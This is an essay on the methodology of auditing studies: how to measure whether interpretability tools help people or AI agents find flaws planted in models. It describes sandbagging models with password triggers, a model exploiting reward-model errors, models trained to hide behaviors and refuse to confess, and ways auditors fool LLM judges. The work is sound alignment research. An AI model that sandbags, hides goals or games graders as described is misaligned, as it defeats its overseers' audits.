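Researchers usually split into a red team, which plants the flaw, and a blue team, which looks for it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added a referee to enforce the rules and judge the answers. Their blue team of three or four people had to work out which of five language models were sandbagging, or hiding some of their ability during tests. The search was not fully open-ended, because the blue team knew what kind of flaw to look for, but most of the rules would suit a fully open-ended study.

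The red team first had to prove that each flaw was real. A faulty model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when a secret password appeared in the prompt. A sound model could score at most 5 points below the model it came from. The red team could also give any model harmless quirks, such as a habit of using double negatives, because real models have many quirks that an auditor has to tell apart from flaws.

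Taylor and colleagues also set the winning criteria in advance. The blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each faulty model was faulty and at most 50% confident that each sound model was faulty, and it had to present clear evidence. In the first phase, the team missed one of the two faulty models and flagged all three sound ones. If the game had included only faulty models, the result would have been one success out of two and no false alarms.

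The way a model was built can reveal its flaw. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) had auditors compare pairs of models, one of which had a hidden harmful behavior. In one round, the auditors noticed that only one model contained LoRA layers, small add-on modules that allow retraining with less computing power. The red team had used LoRA to teach that model false medical advice. Retraining the other model with LoRA on harmless data would have removed this clue. File names, dates and sizes can also reveal which model is flawed.

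Taylor and colleagues looked for leaks by playing a trial game with simpler models, then made new models for the real game. In a smaller study, a colleague who doesn't know the flaw could try to guess it from the files and instructions alone.

Researchers may also unintentionally favor a tool when they choose which flaws to plant. In the original benchmark, Casper and colleagues drew the affected labels at random from the classifier's 1,000, which prevents this bias in the choice of labels. They chose the triggers themselves, looking for varied objects that most people would recognize.

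### A before-and-after test without a control group

Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) ran a famous open-ended test of an explanation tool in *Why Should I Trust You?* They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs they had chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom.

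The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten other photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students wrote whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations showing which parts of each picture had influenced the classifier's answer, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the responses and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

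| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The students had no list of options, so this is evidence that explanations can help people name a flaw. However, the 48-percentage-point rise is not the tool's uplift, because no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. A second look may help by itself, and repeating a question suggests that the first answer missed something. If 17 of 27 comparable students had mentioned snow after a second look at the plain photographs, the uplift would be eight students out of 27, or 30 points.

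The explanations probably did help, since almost everyone mentioned snow after seeing them. But the task was easy. The researchers had picked two photographs that exposed the flaw, and 44% of the students mentioned snow without the tool. Students could also name several features, and before seeing the explanations, all of them also suggested patterns other than snow. A study should ask for one best answer and record any alternatives separately.

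The simplest way to add the missing control group is to give a random half of the students a second look without explanations. If auditors are scarce, each can examine two models with different flaws and use the tool on only one. Half use it on the first model and half on the second, and each flaw appears equally often with and without the tool. Every auditor then contributes to both scores, so one very skilled auditor cannot skew the comparison. Those who use the tool first may carry ideas over to the second model, so the two flaws should be of different kinds.

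### Why four teams cannot isolate one tool's effect

A study with expert teams is closer to a real audit than one with students looking at ten photographs, but each team provides only one result. Anthropic's auditing game had four teams, and three of them found that the model was exploiting supposed errors in the system that graded its answers.

Those three teams had access to the model's training data. The fourth team, which failed, did not. The teams' methods included chatting with the model, asking it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy) and searching its features with a sparse autoencoder. They also wrote the opening of a supposedly private note for the model to complete, and the model sometimes wrote that it should avoid the subject of reward models, the technical name for such grading systems.

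The key discovery was a small set of training documents that described the grading errors. Once a team had found these documents, it could read all 52 errors in them or ask the model to list the errors. The best team found the documents after one researcher had worked with the sparse autoencoder for 90 minutes.

This success may not be due to the autoencoder, because the same team also had the training data and may have had a better researcher or a luckier first query. Anthropic found in a later check that an ordinary search located such documents equally well. That result is better evidence about the tool than the ranking of the teams is. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking.

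Even the effect of access to the data is uncertain if we only count which teams succeeded. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. How the other teams reached their answers is better evidence, because the documents contained the solution.

The teams also had a hint by the time they submitted their answers. After they had investigated freely for a while, Anthropic told them about one of the model's odd behaviors and asked for its root cause and a list of other behaviors with the same cause. The three successes therefore show that teams could trace a known behavior to its cause. To learn whether they could have found the cause without the hint, Anthropic would have needed to collect written answers before giving it.

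Suppose every team with a tool succeeded and every team without it failed. A split that extreme, in either direction, would occur by chance 10% of the time with three teams in each group and 3% of the time with four. Real effects are rarely this clear. A study needs about 42 independent auditors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

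Eighty-four auditors working one 45-minute session each take 63 hours in total. If each needed the 160 person-hours that Taylor and colleagues allowed for the main phase of their game, the total would be 13,440 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. The time required helps explain the appeal of the auditing games Karvonen and colleagues describe, which measure how much a tool helps an AI agent.

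### Time limits

The success that took 90 minutes in Anthropic's game would have counted as a failure under a one-hour limit. Researchers should therefore record when each auditor first names the flaw, and report what share of each group had named it by the end of each hour. These figures show whether a tool lets more auditors find the flaw or just helps them find it sooner.

Taylor and colleagues let the blue team prepare its methods before it received the models, and started timing when the models arrived. Without this preparation, auditors who have to learn a new tool would lose time that the control group can spend searching for flaws.

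They also kept the results of the first phase secret, so the blue team could examine the same five models again with more powerful methods. It had another 80 person-hours, could now retrain the models, and classified two of the five correctly, up from one in the first phase. After the game, both teams tried further methods together, knowing the answers. Taylor and colleagues do not count success at that stage as strong evidence that the blue team could have won, because a method is much easier to get working when its user knows what to look for.

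### Logging hypotheses as they arise

An auditor who gives a wrong final answer may never have thought of the flaw, or may have thought of it and rejected it. Researchers can distinguish these cases using a log of the auditor's hypotheses.

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, kept such a log while 13 graduate students investigated a simulated self-driving car. The researchers had planted a fault that made the car start trying to hit other cars once it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen. Eight students used ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people choose conditions from menus, such as the lane where the car starts, and then plays matching clips. The other five watched clips from a fixed set of 40 that a different program had selected.

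The students first watched two clips of the fault. The researchers told them that the car was trying to cause collisions and asked what might trigger this. The students then used their tool to test their ideas. They could add new ideas as they went, but had to settle on a single answer.

| | ASQ-IT (8 students) | Fixed clips (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Had the exact trigger among their first hypotheses | 2 | 4 |
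| Revised their hypotheses | 6 | 1 |
| Revised them and gave a better final answer | 4 | 0 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |

Judging by the log, the two groups had trouble with different steps. Four of the five students with fixed clips thought of the right trigger immediately, but three of them abandoned it for a vaguer answer. They couldn't call up the clips they needed to test it. Five of the eight ASQ-IT users thought of the trigger at some point, and four of them kept it. One started with a mistaken theory about the car's speed and reached the right answer after nine searches.

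The final scores, four out of eight with ASQ-IT and one out of five with the other tool, are weak evidence of a difference because there were so few students. If the two tools were equally good, ASQ-IT would still do at least this much better about 32% of the time. The first row also cannot show an effect of using the tools on this fault, because the students had not yet used them on it. The study does show that researchers can use a log to find where auditors go wrong, which they could not learn from the final scores.

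Amitai and colleagues asked students to think aloud, recorded their voices and screens, and logged every search. Two researchers agreed on a set of labels for events such as proposing or rejecting a hypothesis. When both labeled the same sessions independently, their agreement was 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

One of the researchers sat with every student, encouraged them to talk and cleared up misunderstandings. Someone who knows the answer can easily steer a student by asking "why?" at the right moment, and Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher's presence probably had some effect. An interviewer who doesn't know the flaw would be less likely to steer the student. A cheaper method is to have auditors type each new idea as it occurs to them, along with their confidence in it, while software records the time.

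### Crowdworkers with a list and experts without one

The SaTML 2024 competition used both formats on the same faulty classifier. In one part, entrants submitted images or captions for the 12 published flaws, and 100 crowdworkers used each set to answer the eight-option questions. In the other, the entrants themselves had to name the objects that triggered four secret flaws. MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that hosted the competition, lists these results:

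| Tool | Rank in the crowdworker test | Secret flaws named by its entrant |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | 1st, beating the earlier record of 49% | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | 2nd | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | 3rd | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | 4th | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Not ranked | 1 of 4 |

The entrants had no list of objects to choose from, but they knew which labels the secret flaws affected. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* also told them that there were exactly four flaws and that natural objects triggered all of them. Entrants had six months and could submit one guess per flaw for a share of the prize money.

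The entrants' 75% isn't directly comparable to the crowdworkers' earlier record of 49%, because the secret flaws were all objects, while the 49% also covers styles, which crowdworkers seldom recognized. On the four published objects, crowdworkers who saw images from all nine of the original tools got 81% right, slightly more than the entrants.

That comparison isn't fair either. The secret objects may have been harder to find, because they fooled the classifier on only 18% to 40% of test pictures, compared with 31% to 43% for the published ones. But the entrants could run experiments on the classifier, while the crowdworkers could only look at the images. Entrants who found nothing had little reason to submit a guess, so nobody knows how many people tried and gave up.

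The same tool could even work differently in the two parts. Crowdworkers saw a fixed list of words from TextCAVs, while an expert could use it to test any word they thought of. *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the four correct guesses as a sign of the tool's potential for interactive debugging. The tool came third with crowdworkers but got a perfect score with its developer, and the difference might be due to the interaction, the developer's expertise, the different flaws or luck.

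SNAFUE was one of the more successful tools in the original survey, but the entrant who used it named only the spoon. This result would be expected if SNAFUE helps people recognize a flaw but not name it, or if this one entrant had bad luck.

Expertise and format changed together in this competition, so we can't tell from its results what effect either one had. A study could separate the two by showing experts and crowdworkers the same images of the flaws and randomly choosing who in each group gets a list of possible answers. It could also ask the same people to answer in both formats.

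### Asking for the free answer first

The two formats can give very different impressions of the same method. In one round of the game by Balappanawar and colleagues, the red team trained an image classifier to answer "truck" whenever a picture contained a small red triangle. The auditors altered pictures slightly to provoke mistakes and compared the effects on the faulty classifier and its sound twin. This method identified the faulty classifier in 82% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and in all of them when a hint directed the auditors to trucks. But it never reconstructed the triangle, and a study in which auditors only had to pick the faulty classifier would have missed this main weakness.

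If auditors answer in both formats, they have to give the free answer first, or they may carry answers over from the list as the medical students did. The study by Amitai and colleagues suggests that a list of options for one flaw can also help with the next flaw. Before the collision task, their students answered a four-option question about a different faulty car. Each option combined a lane with a position, such as "lane 3, below another car", and the trigger in the collision task had the same form.

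Students who watched fixed clips consistently based their ideas on examples from that first question, which may be why four of the five found the trigger quickly. Three of the eight ASQ-IT users suggested causes that nobody had mentioned, such as the car's speed. All eight had answered the four-option question correctly, but only four later named the exact trigger of the second fault. Even fewer might have named it without the earlier list.

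Researchers should therefore collect free answers about every model before they show any list. A session could run as follows:

1. Auditors practice on a model whose flaw is unlike any in the study.
2. The researchers randomly decide who gets the tool, hand over the first model and start the clock.
3. Auditors log each hypothesis when they think of it.
4. When the time is up, they submit one best answer or report that they found no flaw. They may add a fixed number of alternatives, and cannot change any of this later.
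5. They repeat these steps for the remaining models.
6. The researchers then show the answer options for each model, including "none of these", and let auditors consult the same tool output as before.

Auditors should not learn about the last step in advance, because they may put less effort into their free answers if they expect a list. Auditors who examined a sound model should also get a list, with "none of these" as the right answer.

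Auditors have spent a whole session on each model by the time they see the options, which may raise their multiple-choice scores. To measure this effect, researchers can have a randomly chosen group investigate for the same length of time and then see the options without writing a free answer first. If that group scores 70% and the others score 80%, writing a free answer first probably added about ten points. The free answers themselves are unaffected.

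Suppose that, in a study with 100 auditors in each group, 30 name the flaw with the tool and 20 name it without the tool. When they then see the list of possible flaws, 75 with the tool and 45 without it choose correctly. The tool's uplift is 10 percentage points in the open-ended format and 30 in the multiple-choice format. The same auditors worked on the same flaws in both formats, so a difference in expertise cannot explain the gap between the two uplifts.

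## Scoring free-form answers

A grader has to score free-form answers before anyone can calculate a tool's uplift, and two graders could easily get different uplifts from the same answers. For example, one auditor writes "forks turn photographs into cicadas", another writes "it has trouble with insects", and a third writes "it mixes up things on tables".

### A rubric with three levels

Researchers should finish the rubric, a written set of grading rules, before they see any answers from the main study. Otherwise they may adjust it, even unintentionally, until the tool looks good. For a planted flaw, the rubric can give credit for naming the right area, behavior and trigger. The language model in the table has one of the behaviors that Sheshadri and colleagues planted. It gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats other users normally.

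| Level | Fork classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing relevant | "It confuses breeds of dog" | "It refuses too many requests" |
| 1: right area | "It has trouble with insects" | "Its feedback on people's work is unreliable" |
| 2: right behavior | "It sees cicadas where there are none" | "It praises bad work" |
| 3: right trigger | "It sees cicadas when there is a fork" | "It praises bad work by Anthropic's researchers" |

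Researchers should report how many auditors reach each level, because an average of 1.5 could mean that half the auditors found everything and the rest found nothing, or that everyone got partway. They should also decide in advance which level counts as success. A developer deciding whether to delay a release may only need to know the behavior, but one repairing the model also needs to know what triggers it.

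Some answers won't fit the levels. "Forks confuse it" names the trigger but not the cicadas, and "metal objects become cicadas" covers forks along with many objects that cause no trouble. A small pilot will turn up such answers while the rules can still change. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, two researchers graded language models' answers to exam questions by hand. They looked at some of the data before settling on their rules. They accepted an answer that was more or less specific than the reference answer only if it contained everything in the reference, a rule that would reject "metal objects become cicadas."

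Graders should not know which auditors had the tool. An answer can reveal this, for example by mentioning a heat map. Auditors should therefore write their conclusion in one box and their evidence in another, and graders should see only the conclusion. Hiding the evidence also stops a long, impressive argument from raising the grade of a wrong answer. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) similarly removes AI models' reasoning before a judge sees their answers.

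### Agreement between graders

Two people should grade at least a sample of the answers independently. The percentage of answers on which they agree can be misleading, because most answers in a difficult audit are wrong. If 10% of the answers are right, a grader who rejects everything will agree with a perfect grader 90% of the time. Scott's π corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

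P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two graders accept a share q of the answers on average, P_e = q² + (1 − q)². For the grader who rejects everything, q is 5%, P_e is 90.5% and π is slightly below zero. Perfect agreement gives a π of 1.

It can be hard to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), students described the kinds of photograph on which an image model did badly, and two annotators compared the descriptions in 120 pairs. Both annotators called 26 pairs synonymous, neither called 72 synonymous, and they disagreed about the other 22. They agreed on 82% of pairs, but π was only 0.57.

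The annotators' strict instructions said that "photos of broccoli and small children" was not a synonym for "a photo of children eating broccoli", because some pictures would fit only the first description. Graders in an audit study will face similar questions, such as whether "flatters the user" matches "gets more enthusiastic as the conversation goes on". A third person can settle disagreements between graders, but researchers should publish the π calculated before this step.

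### Language models as judges

A language model can also act as the judge. It receives the auditor's answer and a description of the planted flaw, and decides whether they match. The description matters a great deal. *Answer Matching* tested judges on difficult mathematics problems, for which a program could determine the right verdicts:

| Grading method | Agreement with the right verdicts (π) |
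|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3, with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the same problems | 0.26 |

A small model with the reference answer did better than a model hundreds of times larger without it. The last row compares two ways of testing the same model. The low figure means that choosing the right option was a poor sign that the model could produce the answer itself. Most of the errors were problems that the model got right only when it could see the options.

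On free-form exam questions, the better model judges, when given a reference answer, agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. When strong models judged without a reference answer, over 80% of their errors were cases where they accepted an answer that people had marked wrong. An audit study should therefore always give the judge the planted flaw as its reference answer.

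These results cover only questions with one specific right answer. The researchers kept 493 of 800 questions from one exam and 126 of 198 from another, and dropped the rest because they were too vague or had several possible answers. A description of a hidden behavior probably resembles the dropped questions more than the kept ones, so agreement may be lower in an audit.

A judge may also reject a correct answer because it contradicts what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers to quiz questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the replacements. On science questions with random replacements, the accuracy of GPT-4o (2024) fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance. Judges often rejected answers that clearly matched the new reference. GPT-5 (2025) lost at most 2.8 points on any set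 of questions. Telling judges to reason step by step did not solve the problem, but a version of Qwen3 built to reason lost 14 points on the science questions, while the ordinary version lost 49.

Planted flaws are often strange, so this failure could affect audits. The risk is probably greatest with well-known models, since a judge will have read a lot about how they behave but nothing about an obscure image classifier. Before the study, researchers can test the judge on a few dozen answers, including some that describe the planted flaw in different words and others that describe similar flaws the model doesn't have.

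Auditors might also try to fool the judge. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had two language models pad their answers, offer several vague answers when unsure, or give the right answer followed by a contradictory one. These tricks usually lowered scores. On one set of questions, vague answers turned a "wrong" verdict into a "right" one at most 9% of the time. When judges could give partial credit, vague answers raised the score by any amount in 13% to 49% of cases. One small judge, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, gave far higher scores than the others and sometimes marked every answer correct.

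The tricks were simple and the models did not adapt them to the judge, so more sophisticated, tailored tricks might work better. For the three-level rubric, the results suggest asking the judge a separate yes-or-no question about each level instead of asking for a score from 0 to 3.

Even a judge with the same error rates for both groups makes a useful tool look less useful. Suppose the judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If 30% of auditors name the flaw with the tool and 20% without it, the judge will accept 30.5% and 22% of answers, so the measured uplift will be 8.5 points instead of 10. Errors that depend on the group are worse, because they can create an uplift where none exists. For instance, auditors with the tool may use technical terms that the judge tends to accept. People should therefore check every answer the judge accepts and a random sample of those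 it rejects, from both groups.

### Several guesses

Many studies let auditors submit more than one answer, and Sheshadri and colleagues allowed ten. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is right is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The chance that at least one guess is right depends on whether the guesses are independent. If each guess has a 5% chance, ten versions of the same idea have a 5% chance between them, while ten different ideas, only one of which can be right, have a 50% chance. An auditor can therefore score better just by varying the guesses. The judge's errors also add up, so a judge that wrongly accepts 2% of wrong guesses will pass 18% of auditors who submit ten wrong ones.

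Extra guesses can make an uplift look larger or smaller:

| Chance that each guess is right, without and with the tool | Uplift with one guess | Uplift with ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 25 points |
| 30% and 50% | 20 points | 3 points |

If auditors rank ten guesses, researchers can report the success rate for the first guess, the first three and all ten. Readers can choose the rate that matches their situation. The ten-guess rate may suit a developer who can easily test every guess, but not one who has to act on a single report.

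A study that allows several guesses also needs a baseline group that submits the same number of guesses without seeing any evidence. An AI auditor in this group might list flattery, self-promotion and secret loyalties, all of which Sheshadri and colleagues planted. If this group succeeds 40% of the time, a 45% success rate with the tool is unimpressive.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, on tools that describe a model's activations in words. Earlier studies had tested such tools with questions about things mentioned in the prompt, such as a country's currency. Li and colleagues gave a language model the same questions and the prompt, but not the activations. It answered 64% correctly in one experiment and 68% in another, while the better of two tools scored 64% and 61%. Success on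 these questions is therefore not evidence that a tool extracts anything from the activations beyond what is in the prompt.

Patchscopes was the weaker tool even though it had several guesses. It produced one output for each layer of the describing model and was scored as correct if any of them contained the correct answer. With this scoring, it averaged 38% in the first experiment. A version with a single output averaged about 12%, but it also read activations from only one layer, which may explain part of the drop.

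### Sound models and false alarms

If every model in a study has a flaw, an auditor who always reports something has nothing to lose. Imagine a study with 20 flawed models and 20 sound ones, in which auditors submit at most one report per model:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in 20 flawed models | 12 | 8 |
| Sound models wrongly accused, out of 20 | 9 | 2 |
| Accusations that are right | 12 of 21 (57%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

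A study with only the flawed models would report an uplift of 20 percentage points. With the sound models included, auditors using the tool find four more flaws but also raise seven more false alarms. The tool has made them more willing to report a flaw but worse at telling flawed models from sound ones. If they made no other reports, d′, which measures that ability, falls from 1.03 without the tool to 0.38 with it.

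The numbers are small, and the evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. If the tool had no effect, a difference as large as 12 against 8 would occur about a third of the time, and one as large as 9 against 2 about 3% of the time.

The share of accusations that are right also depends on how common flaws are, and probably fewer than half of all models have one. If 10 in every 100 models had a flaw, auditors with the tool would find six of them and wrongly accuse about 40 sound models, so only 13% of their accusations would be right. Without the tool, 31% would be right. Researchers should publish the detection and false-alarm rates separately so that readers can repeat this calculation with their own estimate of how common flaws are.

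False alarms are a practical problem in auditing games. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, the blue team accused four of the five models, including all three sound ones, and was right about only one. Accusing all five would have given it a better ratio, with two right out of five. The harmless quirks had made the sound models look suspicious. Earlier games had not included sound models, so they could not have revealed this weakness. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed procedure for auditing AI agents, also calls for a false-alarm rate alongside any measurement of an auditor's ability to detect problems.

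Auditors can also raise false alarms about models that do have a flaw. An auditor who says the trigger is a spoon when it is a fork has missed the real flaw and reported one that may not exist, so researchers should count both errors.

### True flaws that nobody planted

Researchers have to test each reported flaw on the model, because some will be real even though nobody planted them. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they did not remove the quirks their models had before training.

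For an image classifier, researchers can add the suspected object to photographs and see whether the answer changes. For a language model, they can adapt the method that Sheshadri and colleagues used to confirm their planted behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues used a program to generate 50 situations likely to bring out the behavior and another model to score each response from 0 to 10. They then compared the share of responses scoring at least 5 with the original model's share. If the original model behaves the same way, the flaw was there before the planting. The test also needs a threshold, fixed in advance, for how often the behavior must occur.

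Researchers then class each report as the planted flaw, another true flaw or a false alarm. If four of the tool users' nine apparent false alarms in the 40-model example turned out to be true flaws, the share of their accusations that are right would rise from 57% to 76%, close to the 80% for auditors without the tool. Researchers should still report the planted flaws separately, because they know how many there were to find.

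If several auditors independently give the same "wrong" answer, that is a good reason to test it first. During the development of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, many AI models kept giving the same unlisted answer to some questions, and it was a valid synonym missing from the answer key. In an audit, a shared answer could also come from a misleading tool, so it must be tested on the model.

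Johnson and colleagues relied entirely on such tests, since they planted no flaws. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs and looked for situations where it failed. Two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, grouped photographs that seemed to have something in common and on which the model made many errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs, some from the tools and some chosen at random from the model's mistakes. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza".

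To check a description, the researchers searched for up to 40 new photographs that matched it. They did not know which tool had led to the description or how the model had done on the photographs. They called a hypothesis correct if the model's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on these photographs than on typical photographs of the same object. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 51% were correct.

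Students marked which of the 20 photographs fit their description, but the number that fit had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether their hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 fit, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools pick out failures from a larger category. A student who sees 18 failures in snow will naturally conclude that the model struggles with snow, but the tool may have left out hundreds of snowy photographs that the model handled well.

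A grader who judged these hypotheses by how well they fit the tool's output would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether they were true. Graders couldn't have relied on agreement among users instead, because only a quarter of the groups received equivalent descriptions from all three students who saw them.

The test involves choices that affect the score. Johnson and colleagues repeated it with two other methods. One compared the matching photographs with all photographs of the object instead of typical ones. The other also changed how they searched for matching photographs.

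| Photographs that students saw | Correct, main method | Correct, compared with all photographs | Correct, different search as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The overall score ranged from 37% to 68% across the three methods, so no single figure describes how often people form correct hypotheses with these tools. The advantage over random mistakes varied less. Domino's advantage was 38, 33 and 41 points, statistically significant each time. PlaneSpot's was 14 to 21 points and not significant with any method, even though students found its groups much easier to describe than random mistakes.

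### Counting issues without checking them

Some studies count what users report without checking whether it is correct. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) compared two interfaces for reviewing the explanations that an AI model gives for its answers to questions about pictures. One, ExCritique, has interactive charts and filters, and the other shows the same information in a layout like a spreadsheet. Sixteen people, mostly doctoral students, spent ten minutes with each and flagged as many poor explanations or doubtful automatic quality scores as they could. They flagged an average of 2.44 examples with ExCritique and 1.69 with the other interface.

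Hossain and colleagues state that these figures reflect participants' judgments, not independently verified errors. People raised more concerns with ExCritique even though they opened only slightly more examples with it (6.25 on average, compared with 5.56). But this doesn't show that they found more real problems. If 80% of the concerns raised with the spreadsheet were justified but only 55% of those raised with ExCritique were, people would have found about 1.35 real problems with either one.

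By the same count, the tool would look successful in the 40-model example, where auditors made 21 accusations with it and 10 without it. Participants' impressions can't show whether ExCritique made them more accurate. They said it helped them better understand the quality of the explanations, but the students in Johnson and colleagues' study also found PlaneSpot's groups easier to describe and did not become reliably more accurate. Participants flagged only about 66 examples across both interfaces, so two graders could check them all without knowing which interface each came from.

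## Comparing formats with AI agents as auditors

AI agents can repeat an audit from scratch, so researchers can score one tool in several ways and check whether the scores agree. Bricken and colleagues (2025) made this possible for Anthropic's auditing game by replacing the human teams with agents. AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, expands the test from that game's single flawed model to 56 and scores each tool in three ways.

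### Three scores for one tool

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, by training on either example conversations or invented documents about a model that has the behavior. They also trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It was told that the model it was auditing had a planted flaw, so it never had to consider whether the model was sound. It could chat with the model and, in most setups, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it narrowed its findings to ten guesses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether any of them captured the planted behavior. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

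Audits on this scale cost too much to repeat after every small change to a tool, so the researchers also used two quicker scores.

| Score | Who reads the tool's output | Must think of the behavior | Must question the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a known behavior | A grader who knows the behavior | No | No |
| Naming the behavior from the output | Haiku 4.5, which makes ten guesses | Yes | No |
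| Full audit | Haiku 4.5, which makes ten guesses | Yes | Yes |

For the first score, the grader reads each piece of output separately and decides whether it would help an auditor who did not know the behavior. A tool succeeds on a model if at least 10% of its output passes. This resembles a recognition format, because the grader only has to match the evidence to a stated answer. None of the three scores comes from a multiple-choice test, but researchers could add one with little extra work by showing the agent all 14 behaviors after it submits its guesses.

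Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool's output is informative but audits using it are unsuccessful. The format explains only part of this gap, because the tool's input also differed between tests. For the quick scores, the researchers applied the sparse autoencoder to a single question, "What is your goal?", while agents received its output for 50 prompts. With some other tools, the researchers chose the prompts for the quick scores, but the agents had to write their own in the audit. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could save the output that an agent saw during its audit and score it in all three ways.

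The scores can diverge widely when a tool steers a model toward honesty. Sheshadri and colleagues used the first score to choose how strongly to steer, while keeping the answers coherent. Yet the resulting tool made agents less successful, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and agents pursued these false leads. A grader who knows the planted behavior can ignore false confessions that an auditor without that knowledge has to investigate.

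### Which tools helped in full audits

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. One has the model continue raw text instead of answering in a chat, another has it write the user's next message, and the third makes it begin its reply with words the auditor chose. In the batch versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and collects the responses.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behavior |
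|---|---|
| Text continuation, in batches | 58.0% |
| User messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, in batches | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Text continuation did so well partly because it suited models that had learned the behavior from documents. It led agents to the behavior in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two groups of these models. Given the overall average of 58.0%, its success rate on models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. A model trained on documents that contain a behavior apparently produces similar documents when it continues text. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw can't choose a tool to match the way the flaw arose.

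Five tools read or changed the model's activations. Their average uplift also depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behavior planted with | Weaker training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

The gains and losses almost cancel out. Honesty steering accounts for much of the loss, and the other four tools average roughly three points of uplift. A study would have found that internal tools help if it had used only the models in the top left cell, and that they do harm if it had used only those on the right.

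Sheshadri and colleagues highlight one success for the sparse autoencoder. A model trained on documents was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Agents using ordinary chat found this behavior in 1 of 16 audits. Agents with the autoencoder saw features about AI governance and criticism of governments, asked the model about AI policy, and found the behavior in 8 of 16.

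A difference that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, but the researchers picked this example from hundreds of combinations of model and tool. The model was also one of 12 they had used to adjust the autoencoder's filter. Agents did better on this model with other tools, finding the behavior in 14 of 16 audits with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 of 16 with batches of text continuations or forced openings.

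With 896 audits per tool, the success rates for these 56 models are fairly precise. But the models cover only 14 behaviors, and more audits of the same models would not show how well the tools work on other behaviors.

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The researchers had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behavior, and it found that some models finished their own message and then wrote the user's next one. A mistake in the data for the stronger training against confessing caused this. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success score could not have revealed the problem because it counts only planted behaviors.

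### Why evidence did not always lead to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues give three explanations for the tool-to-agent gap. The first is that agents used their tools poorly. In two thirds of the audits where agents could have the model continue a text, they never did. When they could force the opening of a reply, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The batch versions solved this by writing the prompts for the agents.

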